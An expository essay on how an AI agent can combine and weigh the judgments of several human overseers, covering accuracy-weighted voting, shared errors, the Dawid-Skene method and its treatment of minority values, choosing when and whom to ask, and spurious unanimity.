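The weights also determine how similar in accuracy readers must be for two of them to outvote a better one. Two equally good readers should outvote a 90% reader only if each is more than 75% accurate, because two odds of 3 to 1 multiply to 9 to 1, the odds for the 90% reader. At that break-even point, if all three are equally accurate on normal and abnormal images, their Youden's indexes are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, which differ by 0.2 on average. If the best reader is 80% accurate, the break-even difference is 0.18. Both differences are close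 to the 0.17 that Kurvers and colleagues observed in the back images.

Someone who has answered ten questions without a mistake would get an infinite weight. A simple fix is to add one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to everybody's record. This person then has 11 right answers out of 12 and a weight of 2.4.

A single accuracy figure can also hide the difference between a reader's rate of missed tumours and her rate of false alarms. Suppose a reader detects only 60% of tumours but raises a false alarm on 5% of healthy scans. Her yes multiplies the odds of a tumour by 0.60/0.05 = 12, while her no multiplies them by 0.40/0.95 = 0.42. If she says yes and two colleagues with the same record say no, their answers together roughly double the odds. If one scan in six has a tumour, the chance rises from 17% to 30%, even though the majority said no. An agent that should act at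 a 25% risk, as at the dam, would fail to act if it only counted votes.

### Errors that readers share

All of this arithmetic assumes independent errors. If two of the three 75% readers trained together and always give the same answer, they are always the majority, so the third reader never changes the result and the group is right 75% of the time.

More often, some cases mislead nearly everyone. In *How experts' own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement*, Litvinova, Kurvers and colleagues (2022) call a case "wicked" if the evidence tends to point to the wrong answer and "kind" if it tends to point to the right one. Suppose four cases in five are kind, and each reader gets 85% of the kind cases right but only 35% of the wicked ones. Each reader's overall accuracy is still 75%.

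| Readers | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, one case in five wicked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 84% | 81% |
| 5 | 90% | 83% |
| 9 | 95% | 83% |
| Very many | nearly 100% | 80% |

In the last column, the correlation between any two readers' errors is only about 0.21, but it removes most of the benefit of adding readers beyond the third. A very large group gets all the kind cases right and all the wicked cases wrong, so it does slightly worse than a group of five.

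Shared errors may also explain a result in *The Wisdom of Crowds of Doctors* (2016). Averaging the predictions of as few as five clinicians came close to the best clinician's accuracy. But the average of all 24 scored 0.750 on an index of how well predictions rank patients by risk, while an existing statistical model scored 0.812.

### When confidence helps

If the agent has no record of its overseers' past accuracy, it might give more weight to confident answers. The evidence for this is mixed. Kämmer, Hautz and colleagues (2017) pooled the diagnoses of 285 medical students in *The Potential of Collective Intelligence in Emergency Medicine*. Following the most confident student worked best in groups of up to four, but taking the most common diagnosis worked better in larger groups. With five students, taking the most common diagnosis raised accuracy by 22 percentage points over the average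 individual.

Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting*, found confidence less useful. They studied diagnoses by 260 British general practitioners who read written cases and 30 who examined actors playing patients. Confident doctors were somewhat more often right on the written cases, but confidence was unrelated to accuracy with the actors, where following the most confident doctor didn't help. In both data sets, the most common diagnosis was more accurate than the average doctor's. Following the most experienced doctor generally made the results worse.

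To explain this, Litvinova and colleagues propose a model in which a doctor samples several clues from a case and becomes more confident the more of them point the same way. More confident doctors are then more likely to be right on kind cases, where the clues usually point to the right answer, and more likely to be wrong on wicked cases, where they usually point to the wrong one. In two data sets of mammograms and back X-rays, individual experts were less confident about the cases on which experts disagreed, although none of them knew the others' answers. An agent can therefore use an overseer's confidence to judge how clear a case looks to similar people. This is useful for breaking a tie, but the agent can't use it to detect a misleading case. Before giving confidence more influence, the agent should check on logged questions whether its overseers are right more often when they are sure.

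### Estimating accuracy from agreement alone

Sometimes nobody knows the true answers. Even the MR images of the back had no independent answer key. Two experienced radiologists judged each image, and a third decided when they disagreed, so a diagnosis counted as "correct" if it matched the judgment of these other experts.

Agreement does carry information about accuracy. If one reader is right with probability p and another with probability q, and their errors on a yes/no question are independent, they agree with probability

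pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

More accurate people agree with others more often, provided the others are right more than half the time. For example, with a colleague who is right 75% of the time, a reader who is right 90% of the time agrees on 70% of cases, and one who is right 60% of the time agrees on 55%. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues tested this on four data sets in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups* (2019). The rank correlation between a person's agreement with others and their accuracy was 0.56 for mammograms and 0.83 or 0.84 for skin cancer, world events and the sizes of cities. Good performers gave similar answers, while poor performers made different mistakes. The relationship didn't hold on cases that the majority got wrong, and the researchers warn that it can fail if subgroups differ systematically.

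Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, had turned the same idea into a full method. They estimated how often anaesthetists misjudged patients' health without knowing the patients' true condition. The method starts from a rough guess at the true answers, such as the majority's, and then alternates between two steps:

1. Treat the current guesses as true and count how often each person departs from them. This gives each person's error rates.
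2. Use those error rates to weight everyone's answers, and recalculate how likely each possible answer is in each case.

The new probabilities go back into step 1, and the cycle repeats until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose readers A, B and C judge 100 scans. They all agree on 34. A stands alone against the other two on 18, B on 24 and C on 24. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that half the scans are abnormal and that each reader is equally accurate on both kinds. (The usual yes/no version, which *Ensemble learning using individual neonatal data for seizure detection* (2022) sets out, estimates sensitivity and specificity separately.)

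In round 1, the majority answer counts as the truth. A disagrees with it on 18 scans and B and C on 24 each, so their estimated accuracies are 82%, 76% and 76%. In step 2, A's weight is 1.52 and the others' are 1.15 each. When A disagrees with both B and C, the total is 0.79 against A, which gives A a 31% chance of being right. In round 2, A therefore gets 31% credit for each of those 18 scans, and B and C each lose the same amount.

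| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 6 | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated accuracy of A | 82% | 78% | 77% | 90% |
| Estimated accuracy of B and of C | 76% | 70% | 64% | 60% |
| Chance that A is right when standing alone | 31% | 41% | 51% | 80% |

By round 6 the method gives A's answer more weight than B's and C's combined. After a few hundred rounds it settles on accuracies of 90% for A and 60% each for B and C, the figures used to make up this example. Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure". The method rates A highest because B and C each agree with A on 58 scans but with each other on only 52, hardly more than chance.

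That difference is small enough that luck could easily hide or reverse it in a real set of 100 scans. The method needs many cases. *AGORA* (2026), which compares ways of pooling scores from AI judges, shows that when cases are few, errors in the estimated rates add to the method's own error. It also shows that if quality is a matter of degree and the method sorts items into a few classes, the method may stay less accurate than a plain average however many items it is given. A small answer key can help set the starting error rates. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used 400 human-checked answers to do this for two AI classifiers.

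### A consistent minority looks mistaken

Dawid and Skene's method can also find systematic mistakes. In *BayesPath* (2026), an AI system classified tissue from many views of each slide, and an adapted version of the method estimated which tissues the system typically confused, such as heart for muscle, without using the true labels. Researchers could confirm this mistake because each slide comes from a particular organ. But the method treats any consistent departure from its estimate of the truth as a systematic mistake, including departures by people who apply a different standard.

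Suppose five people now oversee the dam, and the agent has asked them about 100 proposed releases of water. All five know what each release would flood. A, B and C accept flooding a pasture but not houses. D and E think it is wrong to flood anyone's land on purpose.

| Proposed release | Number | A, B and C | D and E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floods nothing | 40 | approve | approve |
| Floods a pasture | 30 | approve | object |
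| Floods houses | 30 | object | object |

Suppose also that each person accidentally gives the opposite answer 5% of the time. The method starts with the majority's view, which is that 70 releases are acceptable. D and E object to about 43% of those, so it estimates their false-alarm rate at 43% and the others' at 5%. Further rounds barely change these figures. An objection from A, B or C multiplies the odds that a release is unacceptable by 0.95/0.05 = 19, and one from D or E by only 0.95/0.43 = 2.2.

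This is worse for D and E than a majority vote. Suppose A joins them in objecting to one pasture release because there are newborn lambs in the field. A majority vote would block the release, three to two. The method starts from odds of 30 to 70 that the release is unacceptable, multiplies by 19 for A and by 2.2 each for D and E, and divides by 19 twice for B and C. This gives a 10% chance that the release is unacceptable, so the agent opens the gate.

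Who counts as error-prone depends on who is in the group. If someone who thinks like D and E replaced C, the method would estimate that A and B miss half of all unacceptable releases.

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, showed the same effect in a larger simulation. It had 150 annotators (people who label data), 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority, and each of 500 items received five labels. Majority vote, Dawid and Skene's method and three later methods all recovered the majority's answers well, but they got more of the minority's answers wrong as the groups disagreed about more items.

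Their own model estimates a separate true answer for each group, along with how often each person answers carelessly. It recovered most of the minority's answers. Its estimates of people's competence correlated with the truth at 0.81, compared with 0.58 for a standard method that assumes one true answer for everyone. On real data, it improved predictions of what people find polite but made no significant difference to predictions of what they find offensive.

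An agent with five overseers probably couldn't use this model. In the simulations, a group that made up 30% of annotators needed five labels per item for 92% accuracy, and a group that made up 10% needed more than 15. Someone also has to say who belongs to which group. Ivey and colleagues suggest that software could infer the groups from people's answers, but they didn't test this. With so few people, the software might treat any two overseers who shared a mistake as a separate group and accept their mistake as the right answer for that group.

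### What to check before treating dissent as error

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends correcting mistakes and unclear instructions but recording disagreement that comes from people's own beliefs. The agent has several ways to find out which of these caused a disagreement.

It can start by checking whether D and E tend to object to the same releases. If each erred independently 43% of the time, then of the 70 releases that the majority accepts, both would object to about 13 and only one would object to about 34. In the example, both object to about 27 and only one objects to about 7. Dawid and Skene's method assumes that people's errors are independent once the true answer is fixed, so a pattern like this suggests that its estimated error rates may be misleading.

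It can also ask the same question again some weeks later. In Litvinova and colleagues' data, radiologists typically reversed 21% of their diagnoses when they saw the same mammograms months later, and the readers of back X-rays reversed 13%. If D's objections to pasture releases were random errors with a 43% chance, she would repeat one only 43% of the time, compared with 95% if she applies a standard and slips 5% of the time.

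Both tests rule out carelessness, but D and E could still share a factual mistake. Perhaps they both have an old map that shows a house in the pasture. The agent therefore has to ask what they think the release would flood.

Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, tried a version of this check on about 20,000 social media posts. Three people had labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and had highlighted the words that justified their choice. Among the test posts where people disagreed, 43% were split only between "hate speech" and "offensive". For these posts, the researchers compared the words highlighted by pairs who chose different labels. In 58% of the pairs, more than half of the words highlighted by either person were highlighted by both, and some pairs highlighted exactly the same words.

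This makes careless reading an unlikely explanation for many of the splits. It is weaker evidence that the annotators held different values, since two people may both highlight a slur but define "hate speech" differently. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that three annotators per post are too few to separate a different threshold from noise. An agent can go further than they could by telling its overseers exactly what "unacceptable" means and asking again.

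Another approach is to estimate how strict each person is. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) does this for human and AI raters of summaries with a Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing:

log-odds of the next higher score = θ − ρ − δ − τ

Here θ is the quality of the summary, ρ is the rater's severity, δ is the difficulty of scoring well on the criterion and τ is the difficulty of reaching that score. Raising a rater's ρ by 1 divides her odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring scores by 2.7 for every summary. A rater with a high ρ therefore counts as strict in this model, but would count as often wrong under Dawid and Skene's method.

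Measures of agreement can miss such differences. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), 11 AI judges' average essay scores differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, although all the judges' scores correlated similarly with human scores. In *Rating the Raters* (2026), all nine language models tested were more inclined than the median human rater to judge comments hateful. If an agent added several such models to a small panel, they could form a majority with its own standard, and the method would then rate most of the people as error-prone.

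Estimating severity helps when grading essays, because examiners may agree on which essay is better and differ only in how generously they mark. The model can then subtract each examiner's severity and compare the essays fairly. For the pasture, however, D and E's objection consists entirely of their strictness, so subtracting it would leave only the view of the other three.

The agent should therefore estimate error rates only from factual questions, such as how far the water will spread. If D and E predict the spread as well as everyone else and still object, the agent has no grounds for giving their answers less weight. It should report the three-to-two split and the reasons for it to whoever has authority to decide.

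## Agents that choose when to ask and whom

An agent that works all day can't ask all its overseers about every decision. They have other work, and waiting for an answer can be dangerous, for example when a storm is coming. So the agent has to decide when a question is worth interrupting someone for, and whom to ask.

### One mentor and the risk of catastrophe

Most of the theory on when to ask gives the agent a single adviser. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that meets a new situation at every step and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Some mistakes are beyond repair, so the agent's score is its chance of getting through all T steps without a catastrophe. If μₜ is the chance of avoiding one at step t, given that none has happened yet, the score is

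μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

Small risks accumulate quickly because the chances of staying safe at each step multiply. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps safely.

The agent's regret is the mentor's score minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach zero as T grows, so that the agent gradually learns to manage alone. The mentor doesn't have to be perfect, but a guarantee of low regret only ensures that the agent scores nearly as well as the mentor.

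To learn anything from past answers, the agent needs some link between one situation and another. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization. If m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, then for any other situation x′

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

where L is a fixed number. Suppose the mentor opened the gate a quarter of the way when the water stood at 40 metres. Doing the same at 40.1 metres must then be almost as safe as whatever the mentor would do there.

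This assumption isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of questions falls to zero, the regret can still approach 1 in the worst case, meaning the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe while the mentor is always safe. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, where knowing the right action in one region doesn't help the agent in another. Because there are more regions than questions, the agent has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess adds only a little risk, but the agent makes so many that the total risk becomes high.

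The guarantee also assumes that the mentor follows a rule from a known class simple enough to learn. The agent keeps a weight for each candidate rule, occasionally asks at random, and lowers the weights of rules that predicted the wrong action. Before it acts on a rule, it checks whether the mentor has taken the same action in a similar situation, and asks the mentor if not. Learning the rule limits the number of mistakes, and the check limits the harm from each one. Together they bring both regret and the rate of questions to zero in the long run.

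Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this to agents that also have to earn rewards and whose actions affect what happens later. They illustrate the difficulty with a choice between two untried actions, one of which leads to permanently high reward and the other to permanently low reward. However cautious the agent is, it can't tell which is which without help from a mentor. They prove that the agent's average loss compared with the mentor and its rate of questions both still approach zero.

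The approach can be extremely slow. If a situation takes n numbers to describe, the bound on the rate of questions shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)). With one number, halving the bound takes 16 times as many steps. With ten, it takes about four million times as many. The agent must also measure perfectly how far a new situation is from the old ones. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, but its simple idea of asking when nothing similar has come up before is still useful.

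### When two mentors would act differently

In both models the correct action is whatever the mentor would do. If the hydrologist would keep the gate shut and the engineer would open it, there is no single correct action, so regret has no single value. The check for similar situations also stops working, because the nearest past case may record the engineer's answer when the hydrologist would have done the opposite.

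Switching between mentors from step to step can be worse than following one of them throughout. Suppose the engineer would release water slowly starting on Monday, while the hydrologist would hold it until Wednesday, clear the campsite below the dam and then open the gate fully. Both plans are safe, but an agent that waits on Monday, as the hydrologist advises, and opens the gate only slightly on Wednesday, as the engineer would, releases too little water too late.

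An agent could avoid this by asking everyone and following the majority. If each overseer follows a fixed rule, so does their majority, and the theorems apply to it as they would to one mentor, provided this combined rule also meets the assumptions. But the agent has to collect three answers each time, and it is guaranteed only to do nearly as well as the majority.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent designed to have several mentors. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes a large negative reward is possible. Once the agent is used to high rewards, it avoids unfamiliar plans because it sees little to gain from them and a chance of heavy loss. If the value it predicts falls too low, it hands control to any one of the mentors. It also occasionally follows a randomly chosen mentor for a while to learn what the mentors know, and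 does this less often over time.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that this agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor at nearly all steps. They also prove that when it acts on its own plan, it won't be the first to cause any event of a simple, recognizable kind. This guarantee therefore covers only events that every mentor has avoided. If the engineer floods the farms once, the guarantee no longer protects them, whatever the hydrologist thinks. The "best" mentor is the one who gets the most reward, so the designer must already have chosen a reward that determines whether flooding the farms was a good result.

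### The hidden utility bandit

Some overseers know more than others, and some are harder to reach. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, a paper they revised in 2026, make the choice of adviser part of the agent's own planning. They build on the bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. In their version, the hidden utility bandit, the agent sees what it gets but not how good it is. The problem has three parts:

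- items, each with a utility that the agent can't see
- arms, the options it can choose, each of which produces items with fixed but unknown probabilities
- teachers, who know the utilities and differ in how reliably they answer and what they charge

At each step the agent either chooses an arm or pays a teacher to say which of two randomly drawn items is better. It tries to maximize its total utility minus what it pays the teachers, giving less weight to later steps.

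Freedman and colleagues' main example is a system that recommends computer science conferences to a student. The items are three types of paper, the arms are conferences and the teachers are professors.

| Conference | Application papers (worth 8) | Benchmark papers (worth 5) | Theory papers (worth 1) | Expected worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 80% | 0% | 20% | 6.6 |
| ICML | 20% | 80% | 0% | 5.6 |
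| AAAI | 20% | 20% | 60% | 3.2 |

If application papers were worth 6 instead of 8, ICLR would fall to 5.0 and ICML to 5.2, so ICML would become the better choice even though the order of the three types would be the same. The system therefore has to learn how much better application papers are, which it can't learn from a ranking.

### Why a noisier teacher can teach more

Freedman and colleagues use the standard model of human choice in this field. A teacher with rationality β prefers item i to item j with probability

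exp(βU(i)) / (exp(βU(i)) + exp(βU(j)))

where U is the utility. Dividing through by the numerator gives 1 / (1 + exp(−β × gap)), where the gap is U(i) − U(j). In log-odds the formula is even simpler, because the log-odds of choosing i are just β times the gap. A teacher with β = 0 tosses a coin, and one with a very high β almost never errs. In between, mistakes become rarer as the gap widens.

| Rationality β | Right when the gap is 1 | Gap of 2 | Gap of 3 |
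|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 50.2% | 50.5% | 50.7% |
| 1 | 73% | 88% | 95% |
| 50 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

The teacher in the bottom row gives the same answer whether the gap is 1, 2 or 3, so the agent knows the order after one reply and learns nothing more by asking about that pair again. The teacher with β = 1 makes mistakes, and their frequency tells the agent about the size of the gap. If she picks the better item 7 times out of 10, that result is about three times as likely with a gap of 1 as with a gap of 2. If she picks it 73 times out of 100, the result is more than 4,000 times as likely with a gap of 1.

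Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) had found this effect earlier in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*. They simulated 21 teachers with rationality from 0 to 4, who compared restaurants on cleanliness, spiciness and vegan food. For each of 100 questions, the learner chose the teacher whose answer it calculated would leave it with the smallest expected error. This worked better than always asking the most rational teacher or choosing at random. The learner began with highly rational teachers, who quickly showed whether each feature was good or bad, then moved to noisier ones to find out how much each feature mattered.

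The mathematics is sound, but I doubt that an agent should look for less reliable overseers. Their advantage exists because the teachers may only say which of two items is better. A perfectly rational professor could settle the choice between ICLR and ICML at once if the system asked which conference's papers she would rather read. Similarly, the agent at the dam can ask an overseer how high the risk of an overflow must be before she would flood the farms, and it would learn more from one careful answer than from many noisy comparisons.

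The method also requires the overseer's errors to be independent each time she answers. A person who hears the same question twice will usually remember her first answer, so the agent can't measure her error rate by repeating the question. Her mistakes must also follow the formula. If a distracted overseer presses the wrong button 12% of the time regardless of the question, an agent that assumes β = 1 will conclude that every gap is 2.

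### When a question is worth its cost

When the agent asks a question, it pays the teacher's fee and gives up whatever else it could have done with that step. Suppose the recommender knows everything about the conferences except whether application papers are worth 8 or 6, and it considers the two values equally likely. ICLR is then worth 5.8 on average and ICML 5.4, so without further information the agent recommends ICLR.

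If the agent knew the true value, it would recommend ICLR in one case, for 6.6, and ICML in the other, for 5.2. That averages 5.9 a day, which is 0.1 more than it would get without knowing. Spending a day asking means giving up a recommendation worth 5.8, so even a question that settled the matter completely would be worthwhile only if the agent had more than 58 days of recommendations ahead of it. A single comparison of application and benchmark papers by a teacher with β = 1 would add only about 0.003 a day, and would take some 1,800 days to make up for the lost recommendation. The near-perfect professor's comparison would add nothing, since application papers are better than benchmark papers in both cases. Here the agent should recommend ICLR without asking.

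Freedman and colleagues' Active Teacher Selection method does this kind of calculation for problems too large to solve exactly. It keeps a probability for each possible combination of utilities and conference programmes, and updates these probabilities after each paper it sees and answer it gets. Before each step, it simulates many possible futures, including some in which it asks a professor first, and takes the action with the best average result. It therefore asks only when it expects the answer to improve its later choices by more than the fee. When Freedman and colleagues raised the professors' fees, it asked less often, took longer to find the best conference and earned slightly less overall.

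### The paper-recommendation experiment

Freedman and colleagues tested the method on 20 versions of the conference problem, with 25 runs of 1,000 steps on each. The three professors had rationality 0, 0.01 and 50, and asking one used up a day but had no other penalty. The researchers compared the method with simpler ones that mixed random recommendations with random questions for the first 50, 100 or 200 steps, estimated the utilities once, and then always recommended the conference that looked best. They designed these simpler methods to resemble common practice in training language models, where developers first collect a batch of human preferences and then optimize.

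Active Teacher Selection earned the most reward and learned the most accurate utilities. It asked fewer questions at the start than the simpler methods but kept asking occasionally throughout. The versions that explored for 100 and 200 steps eventually recommended the best conference about as often as Active Teacher Selection, but they earned less reward along the way.

The comparison somewhat overstates the new method's advantage. The simpler methods based their estimates on the middle professor, whose rationality was 0.01. The table of choice probabilities shows that this professor barely does better than a coin toss, and the agent would hear from them only about 33 times in 200 steps. Part of the difference must therefore come from having a better teacher rather than better timing.

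Freedman and colleagues also tested the choice of teacher separately. In one version, the agent chose only when to ask, and a random professor replied. It earned less throughout and typically failed to identify the best conference. This is strong evidence that choosing the teacher matters when two out of three are guessing. An agent whose three overseers are all competent has much less to gain from choosing. None of the professors was moderately noisy, so the experiment also provides little evidence about the value of such teachers. Barnett and colleagues' restaurant results are better evidence on that question.

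### Vaccines, and how to estimate rationality

Freedman and colleagues applied the framework to a simulated trial of two Covid vaccines to show that it covers more than human advisers. The arms were vaccine A, vaccine B and no vaccine, the items were patients' symptoms, and the "teachers" were three kinds of test.

| Test | Rationality | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom survey | 0.36 | $1.20 |
| Antigen test | 1.32 | $42 |
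| RT-PCR test | 2.54 | $62 |

Active Teacher Selection found the better vaccine with few tests. The simpler methods also found it but tested too much. However, giving out the three options at random without testing anyone earned slightly more on average than Active Teacher Selection, although it didn't reveal which vaccine was better. Freedman and colleagues point out that a trial should also show which vaccine works, and only their method did well at both earning and learning. This means the total the agent was trying to maximize left out one of the trial's two purposes.

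The rationality figures for the tests came from published data on how often each test detects an infection. For people, the agent can estimate relative rationality by comparing several teachers' answers about the same pair of items. If the hydrologist picks the better item 88% of the time and the engineer 73%, their log-odds are about 2 and 1, so the hydrologist's β is about twice the engineer's. The agent can learn only this ratio, because doubling everyone's β and halving every gap in value between items would produce the same answers.

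Freedman and colleagues simulated this procedure with true values of 0.01 and 1, and the mean squared error was 0.061, which is a typical error of about 0.25. They describe this as accurate, but it is only accurate enough to tell a guesser from a competent teacher, not to rank two competent teachers.

### Paying experts for predictions

Learning to defer is a separate line of research on systems that either make a prediction themselves or pay an expert for one. These systems can check the answers afterwards, which makes it much easier to learn whom to ask.

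Training such a system can be expensive, because the usual method collects every expert's answer to every training question. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) collects at most one answer per question. It picks an expert at random and is more likely to pay for the answer if the routing rules still under consideration disagree about that expert. On ten data sets, it matched the usual method's accuracy with less than 40% of the answers. The experts were unusually easy to tell apart, however, because they were simulated so that each was always right about one category and guessed about the others.

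An agent with a log of settled questions could use the same idea to learn that the hydrologist is best on inflow and the engineer on gates, without asking both about everything. It might also help to give the person it asks more information. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) has the system choose both an expert and a source of information for that expert, each with its own fee. An otherwise poor choice of expert can become the best one if the information improves her answer enough to justify the added fee.

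Most of these systems use the expert's answer as it stands. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, treat the answer as evidence that the system can correct. Their example is a weather model that follows daily changes in temperature well but always forecasts too high. Suppose the hydrologist's estimates of the water level at the dam are 20 cm too high on average, give or take 5 cm, while the engineer's are right on average, give or take 15 cm. Without correction, the hydrologist's estimates have a mean squared error of 20² + 5² = 425 and the engineer's 15² = 225, so the agent should ask the engineer. Once the agent has learned to subtract 20 cm, the hydrologist's error falls to 25 and she is a much better choice than the engineer.

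Montreuil and colleagues write the final prediction as

M + Δ(M − h)

where M is the expert's answer, h is the system's own prediction and Δ is a correction that depends on how far apart they are. The system has to settle on Δ before it sees the answer, and it learns better corrections from past outcomes. This creates a trap. An expert looks bad while the system is still learning how to correct her, and if it stops asking, it never finishes learning. The method therefore gives experts the benefit of the doubt while their value after correction remains uncertain.

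On four test datasets, mostly about weather, the method's total of squared errors and fees was 2% to 7% lower than that of the best of seven methods that did not correct the answers. When the researchers gave rival methods the same corrections, one of them did equally well on three of the four datasets, which suggests that most of the gain came from correcting the answers rather than from choosing whom to ask. On one dataset, as the fee rose fiftyfold, the share of rounds on which the method bought an answer fell from 96% to 0.1%.

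The experts were computer models and simulated sensors, which don't react to being corrected. A hydrologist who discovers that the agent subtracts 20 cm from all her estimates may start adding another 20 cm to compensate. The system must also receive the true outcome after every round, whether or not it asked, so the method can't be used for value disagreements.

### One utility function for everyone

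Active Teacher Selection assumes that all the teachers share one utility function and give different answers only because of differences in expertise or context. This limits its use for questions of value, even though its teachers say which of two things is better and it doesn't need to see outcomes. Freedman and colleagues call combining different values "an open problem in social choice theory, and thus beyond the scope" of their work. Barnett and colleagues likewise leave teachers with different tastes in restaurants to future research.

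Suppose the hydrologist thinks sparing the farms is better by 2 units than making the town safer, the official thinks making the town safer is better by 2 units, and both have β = 1. If the agent asks them equally often, their answers split evenly, and it concludes that the two outcomes are equally good, which neither of them believes. If it asks the official three times as often, 69% of the answers favour the town, and it concludes that the town's safety is better by 0.8. The official may have answered more often only because he was easier to reach. The choice of whom to ask therefore affects the agent's conclusion when overseers disagree about values, whereas on a factual question it affects how quickly the agent finds the answer.

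Estimating rationality makes this worse. If a third overseer sides with the official, the hydrologist disagrees with the majority in 88% of comparisons. The model doesn't allow negative rationality, so the closest it can get is to rate her at zero, as someone who answers at random. Dawid and Skene's method led to the same mistake with the pasture. Here the agent also stops asking her, since random answers aren't worth requesting, so it never collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. Freedman and colleagues warn that biased estimates could lead a system to neglect whole groups of teachers. They suggest auditing the estimates and setting rules for how often the system must ask each group.

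The agent can check the assumption that everyone shares one utility function before relying on it. If the assumption holds, no teacher should choose the worse item more than half the time in the long run. Suppose the hydrologist chooses to spare the farms in 18 of 20 similar cases and the official chooses the town in 18 of 20. One of them must have picked the worse outcome at least 18 times, and someone answering at random would do that only about once in 5,000 such tests. After making sure they agree on the facts, the agent should stop trying to work out which of them is the better teacher and put the question to both, however slow or expensive one of them is to reach.

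## When overseers agree for opposite reasons

Overseers can agree on an action while disagreeing about both what it will do and which result would be good. An agent that gets the same answer from every overseer will normally go ahead, and most of the checks discussed so far wouldn't make it pause, because they apply only when the answers differ.

### Two yeses that rest on incompatible beliefs

Suppose the dam has a second gate, which empties into a canal that forks. If the agent opens it, all the water will go either north or south, depending on a sluice that nobody can see. Overseer A wants the water to go north and is 90% sure that it will. Overseer B wants it to go south and is 90% sure that it will. Opening the gate itself lowers each overseer's utility by 0.1.

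| | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the water goes north | 90% | 10% |
| Value if it goes north | +1 | −1 |
| Value if it goes south | −1 | +1 |
| Expected value, by own belief | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Expected value, if north has a 50% chance | −0.1 | −0.1 |

A expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) − 0.1 = 0.7, and B gets the same result with north and south swapped, so both say yes. But if the agent averages their beliefs, north has a 50% chance, and each should expect 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.1 = −0.1.

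The problem arises at any probability, not just 50%. Opening the gate is worthwhile for A only if the chance that the water goes north is above 55%, and for B only if it is below 45%, so no single probability supports both answers. If the gate is opened, one of them gains 0.9 and the other loses 1.1, whichever way the water goes.

*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) uses the term "spurious unanimity" for cases where people share a preference but have conflicting reasons for it. Its example is a poor country that could build a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some citizens dislike the old way of life and want the bridge because they expect foreign goods and people to end it. The others love the old way of life and want the bridge because they expect a little more convenience and no threat to that way of life.

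Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) give the example of a duel in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*. Each man values winning at 1, losing at −5 and not fighting at 0, and each is at least 85% sure that he will win, so both prefer to fight. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) gives another example, in which supporters and opponents of an amendment both back a two-thirds voting rule because each side believes that more than two-thirds of the voters share its view.

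These examples challenge the Pareto principle, which holds that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should too. Mongin argues that a shared preference can guide an observer only through the reasons behind it. At the forked canal, the overseers' reasons conflict, so their two yeses give the agent no reason either to open the gate or to keep it shut.

### Majorities for both premises and against the conclusion

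People can also agree that the answer is no for opposite reasons. Suppose all three overseers at the dam accept that the main gate should open only if a storm is coming and the dam is weak.

| | Storm coming? | Dam weak? | Open the gate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrologist | yes | yes | yes |
| Engineer | yes | no | no |
| Official | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The engineer and the official both want the gate shut, but each rejects the other's reason. The gate stays shut if the agent takes a vote on the conclusion, but opens if the agent takes a vote on each premise and draws the conclusion itself.

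Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) credits Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager with identifying it in courts, where three judges may have to decide whether a contract was valid and whether the defendant broke it, and therefore whether the defendant is liable. The paper also gives a starker case, in which workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Most workers agree that the danger is serious, most agree that the device would work, and most agree that the loss of pay is bearable, but every worker rejects one of these premises and so votes against the device.

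List and Pettit prove that the difficulty isn't peculiar to majority voting. Their theorem covers any group of two or more people who judge at least two separate propositions, their conjunction and its negation. It says that no rule can meet three conditions and always give the group a rational set of judgments:

- Universal domain: the rule accepts every combination of individual judgments, as long as each person's own set is rational.
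- Anonymity: the result doesn't depend on who holds which judgments.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on people's judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

A rational set is complete (it includes each proposition or its negation), consistent (it never includes both) and deductively closed (it includes whatever follows from its contents).

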